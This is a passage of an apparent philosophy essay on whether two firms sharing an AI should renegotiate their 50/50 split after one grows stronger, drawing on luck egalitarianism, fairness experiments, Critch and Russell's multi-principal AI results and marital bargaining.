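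Suppose A has managed the AI carefully for three years, kept it running and never favoured its own projects. A might deserve 5 a year for this extra work. The same record may show that A is a good choice to run the servers, but not that A should decide whom the AI serves when the firms' interests conflict, because good management doesn't make A a better judge of what B needs.

Rawls discusses a political version of the same claim. Edmund Burke thought that great families governed for everyone's benefit, and Hegel thought that a landed class was especially suited to rule. Rawls replies that benefiting everyone isn't enough to justify restricting who can govern. Defenders of the restriction would have to show that people with fewer opportunities would have even fewer without it. He also warns that in a meritocracy, equal opportunity can become "an equal chance to leave the less fortunate behind".

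A test like Rawls's would allow A some extra authority. If A's engineers can stop a malfunction in minutes and B's would take a day, B has a good reason to let A switch the AI off in an emergency, because the delay could harm B too. A general casting vote would be much harder to justify, since B would lose influence over decisions where A's technical skill doesn't matter.

A casting vote would also distort any later judgement of what A deserves. As in the earlier example, A could use it to pick projects that raise its own fallback and reduce the joint proceeds. At the next renegotiation, A could present its higher fallback as further evidence of its contribution, even though the vote helped produce it. Paying A a bonus for a well-run year carries less of this risk, because B can decide the next year whether A has earned another.

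## Whether the gain is luck that should be evened out

If A deserves only part of its gain, the rest may be luck, and B can ask why A alone should profit from it. *Luck egalitarians* take this complaint seriously because their central claim is that it is unjust for people to be worse off through no choice or fault of their own (Brouwer and Kloeg 2024, *Luck egalitarianism*). At 65/35, B would get 30 a year less than A. B did its half of the work, so if A's new strength came from luck, B seems to be worse off in this way.

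### Brute luck and option luck

Ronald Dworkin gave the first account of the view in two 1981 articles, where he argued that people should have equal resources. He divided luck into two kinds. *Option luck* is how a deliberate gamble turns out, when someone accepts a risk they should have anticipated and could have declined. *Brute luck* is how every other risk turns out. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Justice and Bad Luck*, someone who buys a winning lottery ticket has good option luck, and someone who goes blind from a genetic condition has bad brute luck. Insurance can turn brute luck into option luck, because someone who could have bought cover and chose not to has gambled. Dworkin would correct inequalities from brute luck but not those from option luck.

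Arneson (1989), in *Equality and Equal Opportunity for Welfare*, argues that egalitarians should equalise people's opportunities instead of their resources. Suppose two people with the same tastes, abilities and resources gamble for high stakes, and one ends up rich and the other poor. Arneson thinks the loser has no complaint, because both began with the same chance of a good life. To compare two people's opportunities, we would draw a tree of all the choices each person could make and where those choices might lead, then work out how far each could expect to satisfy their preferences by following their best plan, their second-best plan, and so on. These expectations should match, and the two people should be equally able to find and follow the good plans, unless they are responsible for the difference.

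Cohen (1989), in *On the Currency of Egalitarian Justice*, argues that welfare is too narrow a measure. Egalitarians would give a wheelchair to a man who can't walk even if his cheerfulness gives him more opportunity for happiness than most people have. Cohen therefore wants to equalize access to *advantage*, which includes resources and welfare, and to eliminate disadvantages that don't reflect a person's own choices. He treats exploitation, or taking unfair advantage of someone, as a separate wrong.

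On Cohen's broader measure, the two firms would be unequal even after a 50/50 split, because A could fall back on 40 and B only on 10. The neutralising view only keeps A's gain out of the new bargain, whereas a luck egalitarian might also want A to pay B half of that gain if they part, as on B's reading of Gauthier. A luck egalitarian also wouldn't treat the shared AI as special. If a change in the law made A's unrelated business more valuable, that would be brute luck too, and B could hardly demand a share of one windfall while keeping all of its own.

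### When the AI happens to suit A's industry

Suppose the AI turns out to be excellent at predicting demand for fresh food, which A sells, and only fair at designing machine parts, which B sells. Nobody knew this when the firms signed. A's food business flourished, which is why its fallback is 40. The gain seems to be brute luck, so a luck egalitarian would keep the split at 50/50.

But B chose to sign when it could have stayed out, and it should have anticipated that the AI might help one firm more than the other. A can therefore say that B's weaker position is bad option luck under Dworkin's definition.

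The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy has an example that weakens this reply. A farmer must choose between a field with a 75% chance of losing the crop to cold and one with a 70% chance of losing it to flooding. The farmer picks the first and loses the crop. The farmer could have avoided that risk only by accepting one almost as bad, so the loss is mostly brute luck. How far luck counts as option luck depends on how much the person could have improved their prospects by choosing differently.

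B may have been in the farmer's position. If every possible AI partner carried the same risk, B could have avoided it only by going without an AI and earning 10 a year instead of 50. B's position would be different if another partner had offered the same terms plus a promise to leave such gains out of any renegotiation, and B had turned that partner down to save on legal fees.

Cohen accepts that genuine choice is a matter of degree. The more relevant information people had when they chose, the less they can complain about the result. He offers no formula, but a simple one shows what is at stake. Let p be the fraction of A's gain of 30 that counts as option luck. If A keeps that part and the firms share the rest equally, A brings 25 + 15p to the new bargain and B brings 25 − 15p. By Nash's formula,

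A's share = 50 + 15p

A gets 65 if the whole gain is option luck and 57.5 if half of it is. The firms would probably argue endlessly about p, but each would at least know how much its share depended on it.

A also needs to say what B risked when it signed. Brouwer and Kloeg note that luck egalitarians need a *principle of stakes* to determine what consequences people should bear for their choices. B clearly risked its investment. But it risked another 15 a year only if the firms were going to recalculate their shares from their current fallbacks. Whether they should do that is the point in dispute, so A can't show that power-tracking is fair by saying that B accepted its consequences.

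### When A takes a risk that B declined

Now suppose each firm could let the AI redesign its whole production process. The redesign was equally likely to raise what the firm could earn alone by 30 or lower it by 10. A went ahead and got the increase, while B preferred not to risk the loss.

Dworkin's theory favours A here. He argues that people should bear the consequences of the lives they choose, and that those who choose a safer life give up the chance of the gains that tempt others to gamble. If the partnership ended, A could take its 40 and owe B nothing.

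It doesn't follow that A should get 65 if the partnership continues. The table shows the split under Nash's formula for both results of A's gamble.

| Result of A's gamble | A's fallback | A's share | B's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| A wins | 40 | 65 | 35 |
| A loses | 0 | 45 | 55 |
| Average | 20 | 55 | 45 |

B turned the gamble down, but if shares depend on bargaining power, A's gamble still affects what B gets. B loses 15 if A wins and gains only 5 if A loses. B never accepted this risk, unless it did so by signing the original contract. Dworkin's reason for letting A keep its winnings, that A chose the risk, is therefore also a reason not to let those winnings reduce B's share.

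B might have a claim even to part of the prize. If A ran its redesign on computing time that belonged to both firms, B contributed part of the stake. It also matters under Arneson's test whether the firms were equally able to judge the risk. If A had experts who could see that the odds were good and B had none, B's refusal is weaker evidence that it preferred safety.

Some luck egalitarians would even out the winnings of ordinary gamblers too. Shlomi Segall argues that people who bet are responsible for betting but not for how the bet turns out. Peter Vallentyne holds that justice permits a system that pools winnings and losses but doesn't normally require one. People should know about such a system before they place their bets, and A and B had not announced one.

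### When A gets the role that teaches it most

Suppose the project needed one firm to train the AI and the other to prepare the data. The firms assigned the training work to A because its offices were nearer the servers. Three years later, A's engineers can build such a system alone and B's can't.

A will point out that its engineers studied hard. B can reply that its own engineers would have studied just as hard if they had been training the AI. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates this problem with Beatrice, who is talented and works hard, and Adam, who has little talent and makes little effort. If their talents had been swapped, their efforts would have been too. If we reward actual effort, Adam loses out because of bad luck with his talent. If we reward the effort people would have made in other circumstances, some people get less than others who worked no harder. Luck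 egalitarians have no easy way to choose between these rules.

Anderson (1999), in *What Is the Point of Equality?*, rejects luck egalitarianism, but her argument about roles helps B. She holds that productivity belongs mainly to the role, not to the individual who fills it. For example, executives couldn't make so many lucrative deals if they had to answer their own telephones. In the same way, A's engineers could concentrate on training the AI because B's engineers were preparing the data.

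A might say that B accepted its role. Anderson discusses a similar claim by the philosopher Eric Rakowski that miners and firefighters injured at work have no right to compensation because they chose a dangerous job. Anderson replies that people who use the metal or rely on fire protection have in effect commissioned these workers to take the risk for them, and so can't disown the result. A likewise needed someone to prepare the data, and it benefited when B agreed.

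B may even have known that its role would leave it weaker, and trusted A not to exploit that. In another of the encyclopedia's cases, someone cooperates with a partner despite knowing that the partner might take advantage, and the partner does. Under Dworkin's definition, the cooperator has suffered bad option luck, since they took a calculated risk. But the resulting inequality hardly seems just. B has a better complaint here than when A gambled with its own money, because A's strength comes from an arrangement that B accepted for the good of both.

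### Whether removing luck leads to equality

The philosopher Susan Hurley doubts that the wish to remove luck can support equality at all. Suppose two people are stranded on separate islands, one lush and one barren, and someone dumps a shipload of fertiliser on the barren one, which makes the castaways equally well off. Neither controlled what happened, so their equality is as much a matter of luck as the inequality was.

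Luck egalitarians reply that "neutralising luck" is shorthand for the view that luck shouldn't leave some people worse off than others. They accept that luck will still affect everyone. On this reading, equality is the starting assumption, and the distinction between luck and choice determines which departures from it are acceptable. Cohen replied to Hurley that extinguishing the influence of luck is too central to the definition of egalitarianism to serve as an argument for it.

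This answers Hurley, but B then has to defend equality on other grounds. The difficulty is hard to see in the running example because the firms started with equal fallbacks. In the earlier variation, A could get 30 alone and B could get 10. Suppose luck with the AI then raised A's fallback to 60.

| What counts in the new bargain | A's share | B's share |
|---|---|---|
| Current fallbacks of 60 and 10 | 75 | 25 |
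| Fallbacks without the luck from the AI, 30 and 10 | 60 | 40 |
| Equal fallbacks | 50 | 50 |

Removing the luck that came from the AI gives a 60/40 split. To justify 50/50, B would have to argue that A's original lead was also luck, or that an equal split needs no such argument. Someone who holds the neutralising view can stop at 60/40. As with Rawls's argument, though, they need a further reason to treat A's earlier and later advantages differently.

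### Firms, states and the people behind them

Luck egalitarians usually write about people. Arneson measures opportunity by how far individuals can satisfy their preferences, and a firm has no welfare of its own. If B's income drops by 15, the loss falls on shareholders, employees or customers. An investor with equal stakes in both firms loses nothing when A gets 65. If B's owners are rich and A's owners are its own low-paid staff, a 50/50 split could increase inequality between people.

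B can reply that the theory still applies indirectly, to everyone whose income depends on the two firms. But the firms would then need to know who those people are and how well off they are, and the answer might not depend on who gained from the AI. The theory applies more directly to a couple with a shared robot, since both owners are people and each will live on what they get.

The argument for evening out the gain is more promising for states than for firms. People don't choose where they are born, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy uses birthplace as a standard example of luck that seems to make inequality unjust. If two states share an AI and one government negotiates badly, a child born there ten years later took no part in the gamble. A's argument that B chose to sign is therefore weaker when B is a state. But a luck egalitarian would compare citizens, not just governments.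 If the state that gained from the AI is still much poorer than its partner, evening out the gain would take money from people who were already worse off.

### The cost of levelling down

Sometimes the only way to make people equal is to make the better-off worse off without helping anyone else. Philosophers call this *levelling down*. Luck egalitarians have to say that it would improve matters in one respect, which critics find absurd. Luck egalitarians usually answer that equality is one value among several. Cohen, for instance, asks only for as much equality as other values allow.

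Keeping A and B at 50/50 wouldn't normally involve levelling down, because whatever A gives up goes to B. The danger of levelling down is greater if the firms try to prevent unequal gains. Suppose they take turns training the AI so that both learn equally, but the constant handovers reduce the joint proceeds from 100 to 90.

| Arrangement | A | B | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A trains the AI and shares follow power | 65 | 35 | 100 |
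| The firms take turns and split equally | 45 | 45 | 90 |
| A trains the AI and the firms split equally | 50 | 50 | 100 |

Taking turns is better for B than a split that follows bargaining power. But if the firms can rely on each other to split the proceeds equally anyway, taking turns leaves each of them 5 worse off. They would then do better to let A's engineers learn more, without giving A a larger share for the bargaining power it gains.

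Vallentyne's approach avoids many such costs by requiring only equal prospects at the start. The firms could toss a coin for the training role and accept a 65/35 split in favour of the winner. Each firm's expected share would be 50, and nobody would have to measure luck afterwards. But a fair lottery can lead to an ugly result. In Barry's example, a society assigns newborn babies to castes by lot. The babies all start with the same prospects, but most of us would still object to the castes.

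### A larger benefit and a larger say

Anderson would say that the castes are unjust because of how members of one can treat members of another. She thinks luck egalitarians have mistaken the point of equality, which is to end oppression and let people live together as equals. In her view, natural good or bad fortune is neither just nor unjust in itself, but what people do about it can be.

She also finds luck egalitarianism disrespectful, because people have to show that they are inferior to others through no fault of their own before they can claim help, and officials have to judge how responsibly they have lived. B's claim would be awkward in a somewhat similar way, since to get its money B might have to prove that its engineers learned less because of their role and not because they were lazy or slow.

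Anderson would judge A's new strength by whether it leaves B at A's mercy. She counts private domination as a loss of freedom "even [when] entered into by consent or contract", so B's agreement to the terms wouldn't rule it out. Her example of unpaid carers resembles the case in which B closed its research group. One partner looks after the children, which frees the other to earn, and then depends on the earner for money. Anderson thinks the carer is entitled to enough of that income to avoid being vulnerable to exploitation. Similarly, if B gave up its research because the joint project worked better that way, it can object to A using the resulting dependence against it.

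Anderson argues that citizens need equal votes but only enough income to function as equals. Above that level, differences in income trouble her less, provided that the rich can't easily turn their money into political influence or higher status. By this standard, a larger say for A would be worse than a larger benefit. Suppose A offers B a choice between 65/35 with equal votes and 50/50 with a casting vote for A. B's income would be higher under the second deal, but only as long as A chose not to use its casting vote. In the earlier example, A used such a vote to pick projects that left B with 26.

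Critics of this approach can point to ordinary companies, where large investors have more votes than small ones and few people call the small investors oppressed. But small investors can usually sell their shares, and the law limits what the majority can do to them. As with the earlier house sale, the comparison fails if B has no other possible partner.

Anderson's view offers less help with a dispute that is only about money. If B would still have plenty at 35 and the votes stay equal, her view gives B little reason to object to A's 65. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports a related criticism that, once everyone has equal standing, her theory gives no reason to prefer a policy that helps the worse-off to one that helps the best-off. Luck egalitarians can also include social standing among the goods that luck shouldn't distribute, and would then object to A's extra votes as well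 as its extra money.

Scheffler and Dworkin disagreed along similar lines. According to The Wilson Quarterly's *Is Good Luck Unfair?*, Scheffler objected that an autocratic government could give people equal resources in Dworkin's sense without making them political equals. Dworkin replied that a real society of equals needs an equal stake as well as an equal voice and status. For A and B, equal resources and equal say are hard to separate in practice, because A could spend its extra 15 a year hiring away B's engineers, and B would soon have less say whatever the voting rules were.

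### How people judge lucky gains

Philosophers on both sides rely on examples meant to seem fair or unfair to most people, and economists have tested such reactions with real money. These experiments can show whether a principle appeals as widely as its defenders assume and which terms a partner is likely to resent. They can't show which theory is true, because a majority can be wrong about justice.

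In *The Pluralism of Fairness Ideals*, Cappelen, Hole and colleagues (2007) separated choice from luck. Norwegian students decided how much to invest, and the experimenters set each student's rate of return at random. The students then proposed how to divide a pair's combined earnings. The researchers estimated that just over 40% favoured equal shares in every case, nearly 40% wanted shares to reflect what each person had invested but not the rate of return, and under 20% thought people should keep whatever they had earned. Both of the larger groups would give equal shares to two firms that invested equally and differed only in their luck.

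Norwegian students aren't typical of the world, however. In *Fairness Across the World*, Almås, Cappelen and colleagues (2025) ran the same experiment in 60 countries, with more than 65,000 people. According to Science Norway's *Which inequalities do people think are okay?*, participants decided whether to redistribute real money between two other people. The researchers randomly varied the source of the inequality, and this affected participants' choices much more than the cost of redistributing did. But people in different countries disagreed about whether inequality due to luck is fair. The *meritocratic* view, which accepts inequality from performance but not from luck, was most common in the West. Many people elsewhere accepted both kinds of inequality or neither. Norway and China were at opposite ends of the comparison, so two states that share an AI might disagree about a lucky gain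 even if they agreed that it was luck.

They may well disagree about that too. *Attitudes to inequality*, an earlier review by Almås, Cappelen and colleagues (2022), reports that people differ in their beliefs about where inequality comes from, and that richer people within a country tend to be more meritocratic. The stronger partner in a renegotiation might therefore be quicker to think that performance should count. But that is a guess from a pattern across whole populations, which can't show what the partners in any particular firm believe.

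People are less strict than Dworkin about gambles. *Just Luck* (Cappelen, Konow and colleagues, 2013) studied how people divide money after some have taken risks and others haven't. Many participants cared only about whether everyone had the same opportunities beforehand, as Dworkin would, but most favoured some redistribution afterwards. Many also distinguished between inequalities due to luck and those due to different choices. This suggests that people would let A keep more of its winnings if B had turned down the same gamble than if both had gambled and only A had won. Impartial observers made these judgements as well as people with money at stake, so self-interest alone doesn't explain them.

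People judging what others deserve often don't correct for luck that affected how hard those others worked. In Andre (2021), Americans decided how much workers deserved for their effort, after circumstances had discouraged some of the workers from working hard. They rewarded the same effort equally, whatever the circumstances. Some did so on principle, while others understood that circumstances had shaped the workers' choices but made no correction because they couldn't tell what the workers would have done otherwise. A judge like this would probably reward A's engineers for what they learned and overlook that B's engineers never had the same chance. That might be a mistake about fairness, or a reasonable response to not knowing how B's engineers would have done.

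All these experiments involve small sums between strangers, and none of the gains came from an AI or changed what anyone could get without a deal. Bargaining experiments come closer, because the participants have to reach terms with each other. In a 1985 follow-up to the face-to-face experiment described earlier, Hoffman and Spitzer gave one member of each pair the power to choose an outcome alone. Some got this power by winning a coin toss and others by winning a simple game. The experimenters told the game winners that they had earned their position, and they took considerably more than the coin-toss winners. Both groups had the same power, so their willingness to use it depended on how they had got it. If A's engineers believe they earned their firm's new strength, A may press for 65 with a clear conscience, even if most of the gain came from luck.

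An old agreement can also shape what people feel they are owed. Simon Gächter and Arno Riedl (2005), in *Moral Property Rights in Bargaining with Infeasible Claims*, used a quiz to give one person in each pair a larger claim on a sum of money. The sum then shrank and could no longer cover both claims, so the pair had to negotiate. The old claims had no legal force, but they still influenced the opening offers, the concessions and the final agreements. B may likewise feel owed its old 50. But in that experiment both people would have got nothing without a deal, whereas A can leave with 40.

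## What the principals agreed, or would have agreed, in advance

B could hardly complain about losing its old 50 if it had agreed beforehand to the terms on which that might happen. Ordinary contracts may not cover such changes, but three papers on jointly owned AI show why principals who disagree about the future would want their contract to cover some of them.

### An AI that settles bets between its owners

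A policy is efficient if nobody could improve it for one principal without making it worse for another. If the principals start with the same beliefs about what the AI will encounter, then by a theorem of the economist John Harsanyi, an AI with an efficient policy maximises a weighted sum of their utilities, with fixed weights. The principals only have to bargain over the weights.

Critch proved that this no longer holds when the principals' beliefs differ. Each principal judges the AI's policy in advance by its own beliefs. If A expects demand for fresh food to rise and B expects no rise, A will greatly value a promise to favour A if demand rises, and B will expect to lose little by agreeing to it. Critch and Russell (2017), in *Servant of Many Masters*, compare this to two people betting $100 on a piece of trivia. The answer doesn't affect anything else they do, but because of the bet it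 decides who gets the money.

Let w_A and w_B be the weights the principals agree on at the outset. Once the AI has taken actions *a* and made observations *o*, an efficient policy uses weights in proportion to

w_A × P_A(o | a) and w_B × P_B(o | a)

Here P_A(o | a) is the probability A originally assigned to those observations, given those actions. If A thought them twice as likely as B did, A's weight doubles relative to B's. The AI then estimates how well each action serves each principal, using that principal's own beliefs, and chooses the action with the highest weighted total.

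The arithmetic is the same as in Bayes' rule, which we use to decide how far to trust rival theories after seeing how well each predicted the evidence. Critch's proof relies on this likeness. In it, an imaginary coin toss, weighted by w_A and w_B, decides both which principal is right about the world and whose goals count. An AI that does as well as possible in that situation is also efficient for the two real principals. As the evidence for A's beliefs builds up, A's goals get more weight too.

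In Critch's example, Alice and Bob own a robot that will divide a cake. Each values a whole cake at 30, half at 20 and none at 0. Alice is 90% sure that the cake will look red to the robot, and Bob is 90% sure that it will look green. Neither cares about the colour. The table gives the weighted totals when the robot sees red. Both principals start with a weight of one half, and for simplicity the shifted weights are 0.9 and 0.1.

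| Robot's choice on seeing red | Total with fixed weights | Total with shifted weights |
|---|---|---|
| Whole cake to Alice | 15 | 27 |
| Half each | 20 | 20 |
| Whole cake to Bob | 15 | 3 |

With fixed weights, the robot halves the cake whatever its colour, and Alice and Bob get 20 each. With shifting weights, Alice gets the whole cake if it looks red and Bob gets it if it looks green, so each expects 0.9 × 30 = 27. Critch shows that no fixed weights can match this, because at least one of them would always expect 20 or less.

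Small disagreements over forecasts can also add up. Suppose A and B start with equal weights, and each values a share of x at √x, so that an extra million matters less to a firm the more it already has. At signing, A gave strong demand for fresh food a 60% chance in any year, and B gave it 50%. After three strong years, A's weight is 63%, and the efficient split of that year's 100 gives A about 75. After three weak years, A's weight is 34% and its share is about 21.

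In *Negotiable Reinforcement Learning for Pareto Optimal Sequential Decision-Making*, Desai, Critch and Russell (2018) built a simple agent that follows the rule. It moves around a grid representing a frozen lake. One principal wants it to reach goal 1 and believes that every move will succeed. The other wants it to reach goal 2 and believes that a fifth of moves will go astray.

In the first run, every move succeeded. The agent set off towards goal 2, but after eight successful moves it turned towards goal 1. The second principal had given each success a probability of only 0.8, so eight in a row cut its weight, relative to the first principal's, to 0.8⁸, or about 17% of its starting level. In the second run, the ice was slippery and the first move failed. The first principal had thought this impossible, so its weight dropped to zero at once and the agent headed for goal 2.

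Desai and colleagues also estimated how the losing principal would rate its prospects along the way. From each point on the route, they simulated the rest of the journey 100 times using the loser's beliefs. In the first run, the second principal would have remained hopeful until the agent turned, and then its expected reward fell sharply. They worry that a principal in this position might be tempted to end the cooperation. The experiment couldn't test whether a real principal would, because its principals were only sets of beliefs and goals and had no way to leave.

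### What the winner of a bet can keep

If A and B had signed a clause like this and A had won under it, A could fairly keep its winnings, because B would have accepted the risk of losing in return for a chance of winning. Dworkin argues in *The Original Position*, his 1973 review of Rawls, that an actual contract is in itself a reason to settle a dispute as the parties agreed, even if one of them misjudged its interests when it signed. But like Segall, Fleurbaey denies in *Egalitarianism, option luck and insurance markets* (2006) that people are responsible for how their bets turn out.

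A firm gains weight under the rule by predicting well, so A's new fallback doesn't count. A firm can predict badly and still end up with a stronger fallback, for example because its engineers got the training work. If A and B had held the same beliefs from the start, the weights would never have changed, however strong A became. So A didn't win from B in a bet any know-how or customer data that no clause covers, and it can't use Critch's theorem to justify 65.

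Suppose A wins a bet about food demand. The AI then spends more time on A's business, as agreed, which raises A's fallback from 10 to 40. B's agreement to lose some of the AI's time doesn't mean B also agreed to let A use its stronger position to reopen the rest of the contract.

Principals who want to make such bets have a good reason to rule out later bargaining over the results. Suppose whoever loses the cake can block the robot until it hands over half. Both colours then lead to an even split, and Alice and Bob again expect 20 each. Critch and Russell suggest that making the bets in a contract explicit could lead to more successful negotiations, but only if the principals are still willing to uphold the contract once they know who has won.

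A bet may also do little good for the people who make it. Alice and Bob can't both be right about the cake. In *No-Betting-Pareto Dominance* (2014), Gilboa, Samuelson and Schmeidler propose that a deal should count as an improvement only if everyone affected prefers it and they would all still prefer it under some single shared belief. Alice prefers the bet to an even split only if she puts the chance of red above two thirds, and Bob only if he puts it below one third. No single belief meets both conditions, so the bet fails their test. Whatever the true odds, the bet gives the pair a combined 30, while the even split gives them 40.

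Their test allows deals that share risk. In one of their examples, a computer scientist is 90% confident in a start-up but afraid to put in $1 million. An investor who thinks the chance of success is only 30% provides the money in return for half the profit. The two disagree about the odds, but both would still want the deal if they shared the scientist's belief. Gilboa, Samet and Schmeidler contrast ordinary agreement with that of two men who both want a duel because each is at least 85% sure he will win. Mongin (2016) calls agreement that rests on conflicting reasons "spurious unanimity". Gilboa and Samuelson later suggested, in *No-betting Pareto under ambiguity*, that the no-betting test may be too narrow for people who don't reason with precise probabilities. Firms building a new kind of AI may well be among them.

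A bet that fails the test may still bind B. But B's consent is then weaker evidence that the terms were good for both firms, since B may have signed only because it was wrong about the future.

Alice and Bob also have to report their forecasts honestly. Suppose Alice pretends to think that red and green are equally likely, and the starting weights stay equal. When the robot sees green, halving the cake now scores 28 and giving it all to Bob scores 27, so Alice gets half even when she loses. On red, she still gets everything. By her true beliefs she expects 29 instead of 27, while Bob expects 18, less than he would get from an even split.

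A reviewer for NeurIPS (2018), which published the experiment, thought the rule would remove the temptation to cheat because it rewards principals whose models fit the facts. The cake example suggests the temptation would remain, and Critch lists honest reporting among the unsolved problems. Another reviewer doubted that people would insist on an efficient policy, since they often prefer a fairer one.

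Critch's theorem also assumes that the principals know each other's beliefs and still disagree. If A had run private tests showing that the AI would excel at predicting food sales, B would have been betting against someone who already had strong evidence of the outcome.

### What the firms would have insured against

In the running example, A and B made no bet. Their contract doesn't cover what should happen if one firm's fallback rises, but we can ask what they would have agreed if they had thought of it.

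Dworkin's theory of equality includes a way to set compensation for people who had no chance to insure themselves against bad luck. As Williams and Otsuka explain in *Equality, Ambition and Insurance*, we imagine equally wealthy people who know how luck varies across their society but not how lucky they will be. They decide how much insurance to buy, guided by their own values and attitudes to risk. Society then compensates the unlucky as much as that insurance would have. This method limits compensation as well as justifying it, since people wouldn't buy insurance that cost far more than it was worth to them.

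A and B each face the risk that the AI will raise the other firm's fallback to 40. If shares follow power, the lucky firm gets 65 and the unlucky one 35. With full insurance, the lucky firm would pay the other 15, which amounts to a fixed 50/50 split. The table compares power-based shares with the fixed split, first for firms that value a share of x at √x and then for firms that value it at x.

| Case | Value of a fixed 50/50 | Value of the 65/35 gamble |
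|---|---|---|
| √x, even odds, either firm | 7.07 | 6.99 |
| √x, A is 80% likely to be strengthened, to A | 7.07 | 7.63 |
| √x, A is 80% likely to be strengthened, to B | 7.07 | 6.35 |
| x, even odds, either firm | 50 | 50 |

With even odds and a utility function of √x, both firms would choose to keep the new strength out of the bargain. The preference is mild, because each firm values the gamble as much as a guaranteed 48.85. Together they would give up at most about 2.3 a year to avoid it. Both would much prefer the gamble to the training rota, which left each firm with 45.

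If the AI was always 80% likely to strengthen A, and A knew this, A would refuse a fixed 50/50 split, as it would at any probability above about 54%. But both firms would still prefer some fixed split to the gamble. At 59/41, A's share is worth 7.68 to A and B's is worth 6.40 to B, and each is more than the gamble is worth to that firm. A's better odds would therefore increase the fixed share it could ask for, but wouldn't give it a reason to let the shares change with bargaining power later.

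Overconfidence could produce a different contract. Suppose A and B are each 80% sure of being the stronger firm. Each then values the gamble at 7.63, so both would sign a power-tracking clause, just as the two men want their duel. If the firms agreed on the odds, whatever those odds were, they would not both prefer the clause.

If firms value each extra dollar equally, they have no reason to prefer either rule. Two firms whose shareholders own small stakes in many companies may come close to valuing money this way. A couple who live on what their robot earns are unlikely to, as are two states whose hospitals depend on a shared AI.

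Dworkin would use even odds, since the imaginary buyers don't know their own prospects. Their ignorance, like that in Rawls's original position, is assumed for the sake of fairness, and real firms may have known more. Letting A use its knowledge that it had an 80% chance comes closer to what the firms would really have agreed, but it also lets A profit from its better odds of being lucky.

Otsuka objects that an equal opportunity to insure doesn't make people equal if the insurance can't fully compensate the unlucky. Suppose everyone runs the same risk of a terrible mental illness, and the only insurance available is very expensive and pays for a treatment that barely works. Then someone discovers a cure that cheap insurance can cover. Otsuka thinks the discovery brings society closer to equality. Dworkin denies this, because people already faced the risk on equal terms.

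This dispute doesn't affect risk-averse firms with even odds, since their insurance would cover the whole 15. But firms that don't mind risk might buy no insurance, and Dworkin's test would then permit a 65/35 split. Otsuka could still object that B ended up with 30 less than A through no choice of its own.

### Leaving a principal part of what its effort adds

A fixed split can make partners lazy, much as full insurance can make people careless. Suppose A could send its engineers on a course that would cost A 5 a year and add 8 a year to the joint proceeds. Under a fixed 50/50 split, A would get only 4 of the 8, so it wouldn't pay for the course. If A could keep three quarters of what it added, it would get 6 and come out 1 ahead, and B would gain 2 at no cost. Both firms would accept such a clause in advance, because both would gain whichever of them turned out to have the promising engineers.

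This is a good argument for letting shares partly track a principal's contribution. A needs to keep at least 5 of the 8 to cover its costs, and B has no reason to offer much more. Like the bonus Rawls would allow, the payment has to make the other party better off too.

The same argument counts against letting shares track fallbacks. Suppose the course still costs 5, but it raises the fallback of the firm that pays for it from 10 to 30 and adds nothing to the joint proceeds. If the firms bargain by Nash's formula, their shares after paying for the course are:

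| | B doesn't pay for a course | B pays for a course |
|---|---|---|
| A doesn't pay for a course | A 50, B 50 | A 40, B 55 |
| A pays for a course | A 55, B 40 | A 45, B 45 |

Each firm does better by paying, whatever the other does, so both pay and both end up with 45. They would have done better to agree at the start that a higher fallback wouldn't change the split. A course might improve both the joint project and the fallback of the firm that pays for it. The firms could then reward the part of the improvement that shows up in the joint proceeds and ignore the rest, which that firm would keep anyway if the partnership ended.

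With an incentive clause, A and B also don't have to separate effort from lucky talent. They only need to know whether the payment would change what A does.

But a payment can only change what A does if B promises it beforehand. A larger share today can't have encouraged A's engineers to learn what they already know. A might reply that it will make no further effort if past effort goes unrewarded. B could meet that concern by offering a bonus for future improvements, without agreeing to 65/35.

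### An agreement that nobody made

A can object that it never bought any insurance. Dworkin's complaint against Rawls, that a hypothetical contract is "no contract at all", also applies to the insurance device. *Freedom, Markets, and Well-Being* (2023), a set of Pomona College course notes, makes this objection from the point of view of someone who never chose the imaginary policy and so never exercised any option.

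Dworkin also gives an example that is more favourable to B. Two poker players find mid-hand that the deck is a card short. One suggests throwing in the hand, but the other refuses because they know they are about to win. The first player can say that the second would certainly have agreed to this solution before the game. Dworkin thinks this imagined agreement adds nothing beyond pointing out that the solution is so obviously fair that only someone with an immediate interest in refusing could disagree.

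A resembles the player with the winning hand, since it is asking for a rule after learning that the rule will favour it. But neutralising is a less obvious solution than throwing in a hand, because the case for it depends on the odds at signing and on how much each firm dislikes risk. A may therefore have honest reasons to disagree.

Why someone would have agreed also matters. In another version of the poker case, a player would have accepted a rule only because they badly wanted to join the game. Dworkin thinks this gives them no reason to accept it now. If B would have signed a power-tracking clause because it was desperate for a partner, A can't treat that as a reason for 65/35. B can't rely on what A might have signed under pressure, either.

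Stark (2000), in *Hypothetical Consent and Justification*, argues that critics have taken the objection too far. A rule against harming people binds us even if we never consented to it. A philosopher can therefore use imagined consent to work out which moral rules are justified without pretending that anyone made a promise. The objection is strongest where we would normally expect real consent. A can say that a commercial contract is such a case, and that B has no right to add a clause to it.

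B's best reply is that the contract doesn't specify A's share if A stays, so a power-tracking rule and a neutralising rule would both add a term that the firms never wrote. In Dworkin's example, the seller already owned the painting, so an imagined sale couldn't take it away, but neither firm already owns the disputed 15. If the contract did assign the 15, for example by giving A a larger share once A had trained its own engineers, what the firms might have agreed instead would no longer matter.

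Dworkin allows that imagined consent can matter when it reflects what someone wanted at the time. A doctor who finds a man unconscious and bleeding may give him a transfusion if there is every reason to think he would have agreed to it then. By analogy, A and B should fill the gap in their agreement with the terms they would have chosen at signing, given what they believed then. If they disliked risk and thought the odds were even, those terms are 50/50. If both knew the AI was 80% likely to strengthen A, something like 59/41 is more plausible. B could still argue for 50/50 by saying that A's better odds were themselves a matter of luck, but that argument would rely on a view about fairness, not on what A would have agreed to.

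## How courts divide strength gained in a marriage or partnership

Courts often have to settle questions like this one because the parties never agreed on an answer. Few couples write down what should happen if one of them becomes a surgeon with the other's financial support, and business partners may never discuss who can keep an opportunity that comes to one of them through the firm.

### Exit and voice in a marriage

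In *Justice, Gender, and the Family* (1989), the philosopher Susan Moller Okin described how an ordinary marriage can make one spouse stronger. The husband puts his career first, and the wife does most of the housework and childcare. Each year adds to his experience and pay and reduces what she could earn alone. The arrangement may make sense for the household, especially if he already earns more, but if they divorce, he keeps most of the benefit.

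Okin built on the economist Albert Hirschman's argument that people who can easily leave an organisation have more influence within it. She argued that the spouse with better prospects outside the marriage has more say over money, where the couple lives and who does the chores. He can then resist any change to the division of labour that made him stronger.

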